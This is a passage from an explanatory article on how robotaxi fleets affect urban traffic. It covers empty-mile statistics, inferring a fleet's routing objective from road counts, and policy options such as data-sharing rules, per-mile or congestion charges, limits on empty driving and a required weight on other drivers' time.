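For New York, the main estimate comes from Hunter College's Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program and Open Plans, a group that campaigns for more liveable streets. Their report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, concludes that replacing Uber and Lyft cars with robotaxis would increase traffic. Kuntzman (2026), in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic*, gives the figures behind this. (His outlet, Streetsblog, shares a parent company with Open Plans.)

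For each mile with a passenger, robotaxis in California drove 0.71 miles empty, 45% more than the 0.49 for New York's ride-hailing cars. Including the passenger mile, the totals are 1.71 and 1.49 miles, so robotaxis would drive 14.8% further to carry the same passengers. Kuntzman incorrectly describes the 14.8% as the difference in empty driving.

If New York had 2,000 robotaxis and they replaced no existing taxi trips, they would add 293,800 miles of driving a day. If they replaced only Uber and Lyft trips, the increase would be about 38,000 miles under the same assumptions. Parking less could add more than those 38,000 miles. Robotaxis in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and if that share fell to 25% in New York, the fleet would drive roughly another 62,000 miles a day.

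The comparison is between California and New York. New York is denser, so a robotaxi there might find its next passenger sooner. But the California rate has risen since the report. At the latest figure of 0.92 empty miles, robotaxis would drive 29% further than ride-hailing cars, although that figure comes from a single quarter that may not be typical.

Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Kuntzman in July 2026 that the company's empty driving in California was decreasing over time. Its empty driving increased sharply that quarter, however. He also objected that Waymo would never replace all of New York's ride-hailing fleet, since it had about 3,500 cars nationwide and New York had more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. This is a fair point about total traffic, but it doesn't affect the comparison per passenger mile.

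A more optimistic study from Southern Methodist University suggests that driverless vehicles may reduce congestion around Dallas and Fort Worth, as Wood (2026) reports in *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain*. This need not contradict the other results, since traffic could speed up despite extra driving if the vehicles followed each other closely enough. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, is studying how cities can accommodate robotaxi fleets. According to Engineers Online's *Robotaxi vraagt om nieuwe inrichting van de stad* (2026), robotaxis could make cities and outlying areas easier to reach, but may add traffic unless cities manage it.

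### Why an empty car might circle

In 2019 Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, pointed out that the owner of an autonomous car has a reason to keep it driving when nobody needs it. Cruising costs the owner only electricity, wear and depreciation, which can be less than the price of parking downtown (summarised in Plautz, 2019, *Study*).

Cruising is even cheaper when the car drives slowly. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs 20 cents a mile, cruising costs $2 an hour at 10 miles per hour but only 40 cents an hour at 2 miles per hour. The owner therefore saves money when the car is stuck in traffic, including traffic it helps to cause. In Millard-Ball's model, as few as 2,000 such cars could slow traffic in downtown San Francisco to less than 2 miles per hour.

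This is an early example of autonomous cars saving their owners money at other people's expense, but it applies better to private cars than to robotaxis. A private car may have nothing to do until its owner leaves work, whereas a robotaxi can't earn money while it is stuck in traffic, and it also delays its operator's other passengers if the operator has many cars nearby. Waymo's fleet around San Francisco doesn't test the prediction, because its cars serve a large area and spend much of their empty time parked.

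### Inferring a fleet's objective from traffic counts

To learn how an operator chooses routes, a city could start with roadside counters, which record how many vehicles use each road but not which of them belong to the fleet. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* examines how much a city could learn from these counts. It assumes that the city knows the fleet's size and objective, and how travel time on each route depends on traffic. The city then solves the inverse fleet assignment problem, which means calculating how many fleet vehicles are on each route.

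In the earlier example of two commuter roads, A takes 10 + 0.01q minutes and B takes 15 + 0.01q. The city counts 725 vehicles on A and 275 on B, so trips take 17.25 and 17.75 minutes. It knows that 600 of the vehicles belong to a selfish fleet. If such a fleet uses both roads, it makes t + f·t′ equal on both, where f is the number of fleet vehicles on a road. Road B is half a minute slower, so the fleet must have 50 more vehicles on A than on B, which means 325 on A and 275 on B.

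To see when this works in general, let q be the total number of vehicles on a route. With weights λ_F on the fleet's travel time and λ_H on human drivers' travel time, the controller equalises

λ_F·t + λ_H·q·t′ + (λ_F − λ_H)·f·t′

across the separate routes that the fleet uses. The counts fix everything except f. If λ_F is larger than λ_H, moving fleet vehicles to a route in the calculation raises this value there and lowers it on the route they left, so at most one division of the fleet can fit. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* proves this for selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets, under mild conditions on travel times. On networks where routes overlap, the counts still determine how many fleet vehicles use each link.

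For a social fleet the two weights are equal, so the last term disappears. If the city counts 625 vehicles on A and 375 on B, which is the system optimum, a social fleet of 600 could have from 225 to 600 of its vehicles on A. An altruistic fleet's routing can also be ambiguous. Suppose three separate routes carry 30, 30 and 40 vehicles, and 30 of the 100 belong to the fleet. The fleet might fill either the first route or the second, because on either one it would delay no human drivers.

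#### When the objective is unknown

A city that knows the fleet's objective can use the theorem to find the fleet's routes. The theorem doesn't identify the objective, and total vehicle counts may not be enough to do so. The example's totals of 725 vehicles on A and 275 on B also fit a disruptive fleet that gives human drivers' travel time a weight of −1 and has 425 vehicles on A and 175 on B.

The city could tell these fleets apart if it also counted fleet vehicles separately. Let w be the number of minutes of its own travel time that the fleet would give up to save human drivers one minute, and let h be the number of human drivers on a road. If the fleet uses both roads,

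w = ((t_B + f_B·t_B′) − (t_A + f_A·t_A′)) / (h_A·t_A′ − h_B·t_B′)

With 325 fleet vehicles on A, both terms in the numerator are 20.5 minutes, so w is 0 and the fleet is selfish. With 425 on A, the numerator is 19.5 − 21.5 and the denominator is 3 − 1, so w is −1. Robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, so a city could get these counts with cameras. People following the same navigation service in ordinary cars, another kind of fleet the paper covers, would be harder to identify.

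Even perfect counts can leave the fleet's objective uncertain. In the earlier example, selfish and malicious controllers both sent all 100 vehicles down A. Any w below about 0.11 would produce the same routes, so the counts would rule out a social fleet but would not distinguish a selfish fleet from a malicious one.

Real operators also have reasons for their routes that these models leave out. While Waymo was keeping its cars off motorways in 2026, an observer unaware of the policy might have concluded that it was taking slower roads to benefit other drivers.

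Errors in the travel-time functions also matter. If road B takes 15.5 minutes when empty but the city believes it takes 15, the city's estimate of how many of the selfish fleet's vehicles are on road A will be off by 25. That error is tolerable for a fleet of 600, but it makes the estimate useless for a fleet of 20. At today's fleet sizes, ordinary errors in traffic counts could easily exceed the number of robotaxis on a road.

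### Data-sharing duties

Requiring operators to provide their routes would be simpler. California already has a reporting rule in force, but operators claim confidentiality for much of the data. The public can see monthly totals for trips, passengers and the three types of driving: waiting for a request, travelling to a pick-up and carrying a passenger. Hubbard notes that trip counts by neighbourhood remain hidden.

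This is enough to measure empty driving, but not to check how a fleet affects particular roads. Open Plans wants robotaxi companies to share enough data for independent analysis. The operators' concern is understandable, because competitors could use detailed records to see where demand is highest, and the records might reveal passengers' movements. A regulator could reduce both risks by collecting hourly counts of fleet vehicles on each road instead of records of individual trips, and by publishing the counts after a delay.

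### Charges

Open Plans also wants cities to consider fees that reflect and reduce robotaxis' effect on streets. The case for charging by the mile is that an empty car takes up as much road as a full one. Teicher replied that Waymo already has a reason to avoid empty driving because it owns its cars and pays for every mile. That is a real incentive, but it reflects only Waymo's own costs, not the delay to other people.

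A charge per mile discourages empty driving but can make routing worse. Suppose road B is three miles longer than A, the charge is 20 cents a mile, and the selfish operator of the 600 vehicles values a minute of travel at 30 cents. The charge makes B seem two minutes slower, so the operator moves 75 vehicles from B to A. Fifty human drivers then move from A to B, and every trip takes 17.5 minutes, as it did before there was a fleet, so the charge cancels the whole benefit of the fleet's coordination.

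A congestion charge could do better if it depended on delay. A selfish operator already counts the delay to its own vehicles, so it needs to pay only for the delay to human drivers, h·t′. In the example, this charge is equivalent to 4 minutes on A, where all 400 human drivers are, and nothing on B. The operator would then reach the system optimum by sending 225 vehicles down A and 375 down B. If the city charged the full externality, 6.25 minutes on A and 3.75 on B, the operator would count the delay to its own vehicles twice and leave about 662 vehicles in total on A instead of the optimal 625.

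A large operator therefore has a good argument for paying less per vehicle than an individual driver would under an ideal toll, but a weaker argument for paying nothing.

Circling requires a different charge. With a fee of 50 cents a mile, the private car in the earlier example would pay $5 an hour at 10 miles per hour but only $1 at 2 miles per hour, so it would have even more reason to crawl. A charge per minute on busy streets would avoid this, but a car that had paid a daily charge to enter the city centre could still circle all day. New York City began charging vehicles to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, but taxis and ride-hailing cars pay a surcharge on each passenger trip instead, so the scheme doesn't charge them for empty driving.

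### Limits on empty driving

A city could instead limit the share of miles or time that a fleet drives empty. New York's taxi regulator adopted such a limit for ride-hailing companies in 2019, but a judge struck it down that December after Uber sued.

Such limits are easy to understand, and California already collects the data needed to enforce one. But they can be crude. With a limit of 45%, Waymo would have complied in the second quarter of 2026 and broken the rule in the third, possibly because it was expanding. An operator could also meet a limit by refusing trips to remote areas or by taking passengers the long way round. A car that drives 3 miles empty and 4 with a passenger is empty for 43% of the distance. Adding an unnecessary mile with the passenger on board would reduce that to 38%.

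Waymo and its critics agree that parking is part of the problem. Teicher said that cars drive less when they can wait at the kerb, and offered to share with New York what the company has learned. Open Plans wants the city to update its parking policies, but it also wants less emphasis on vehicles that carry one person or group at a time. More waiting space for robotaxis could reduce empty driving, though it would take space from other uses.

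### A required weight on other people's time

The most direct way to regulate routing would be to set the operator's objective. A city could require the fleet's controller to minimise T_F + w·T_H, where T_F is the fleet's travel time, T_H is human drivers' travel time and w is a fixed weight. This kind of rule seems to exist only in theory so far, but regulators could make it a condition of a permit, such as the approval California's commission gave Waymo in August 2026 to expand to 18 counties.

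The rule would cover costs that per-mile charges miss, without requiring the city to set a separate price for each road. Operators could object that their passengers would get slower trips while rivals' passengers and private drivers wouldn't. They could also point out that a high weight can make traffic worse if the controller doesn't anticipate how human drivers will respond. Hill and Brown's compromise weights of 0.2 to 0.3 would reduce that risk.

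A city would find it difficult to check compliance from total traffic counts. On the two commuter roads, if the city mistakenly records ten vehicles on A instead of B, its estimate of the fleet vehicles on A is off by 10 for a selfish fleet, 19 for a fleet with a weight of 0.3, and 190 for a weight of 0.9. The more a city requires an operator to consider other people, the less it can learn from total counts about whether the operator complies. The city would need separate counts of fleet vehicles, so if it required a weight, it would probably also have to require the operator to share data.
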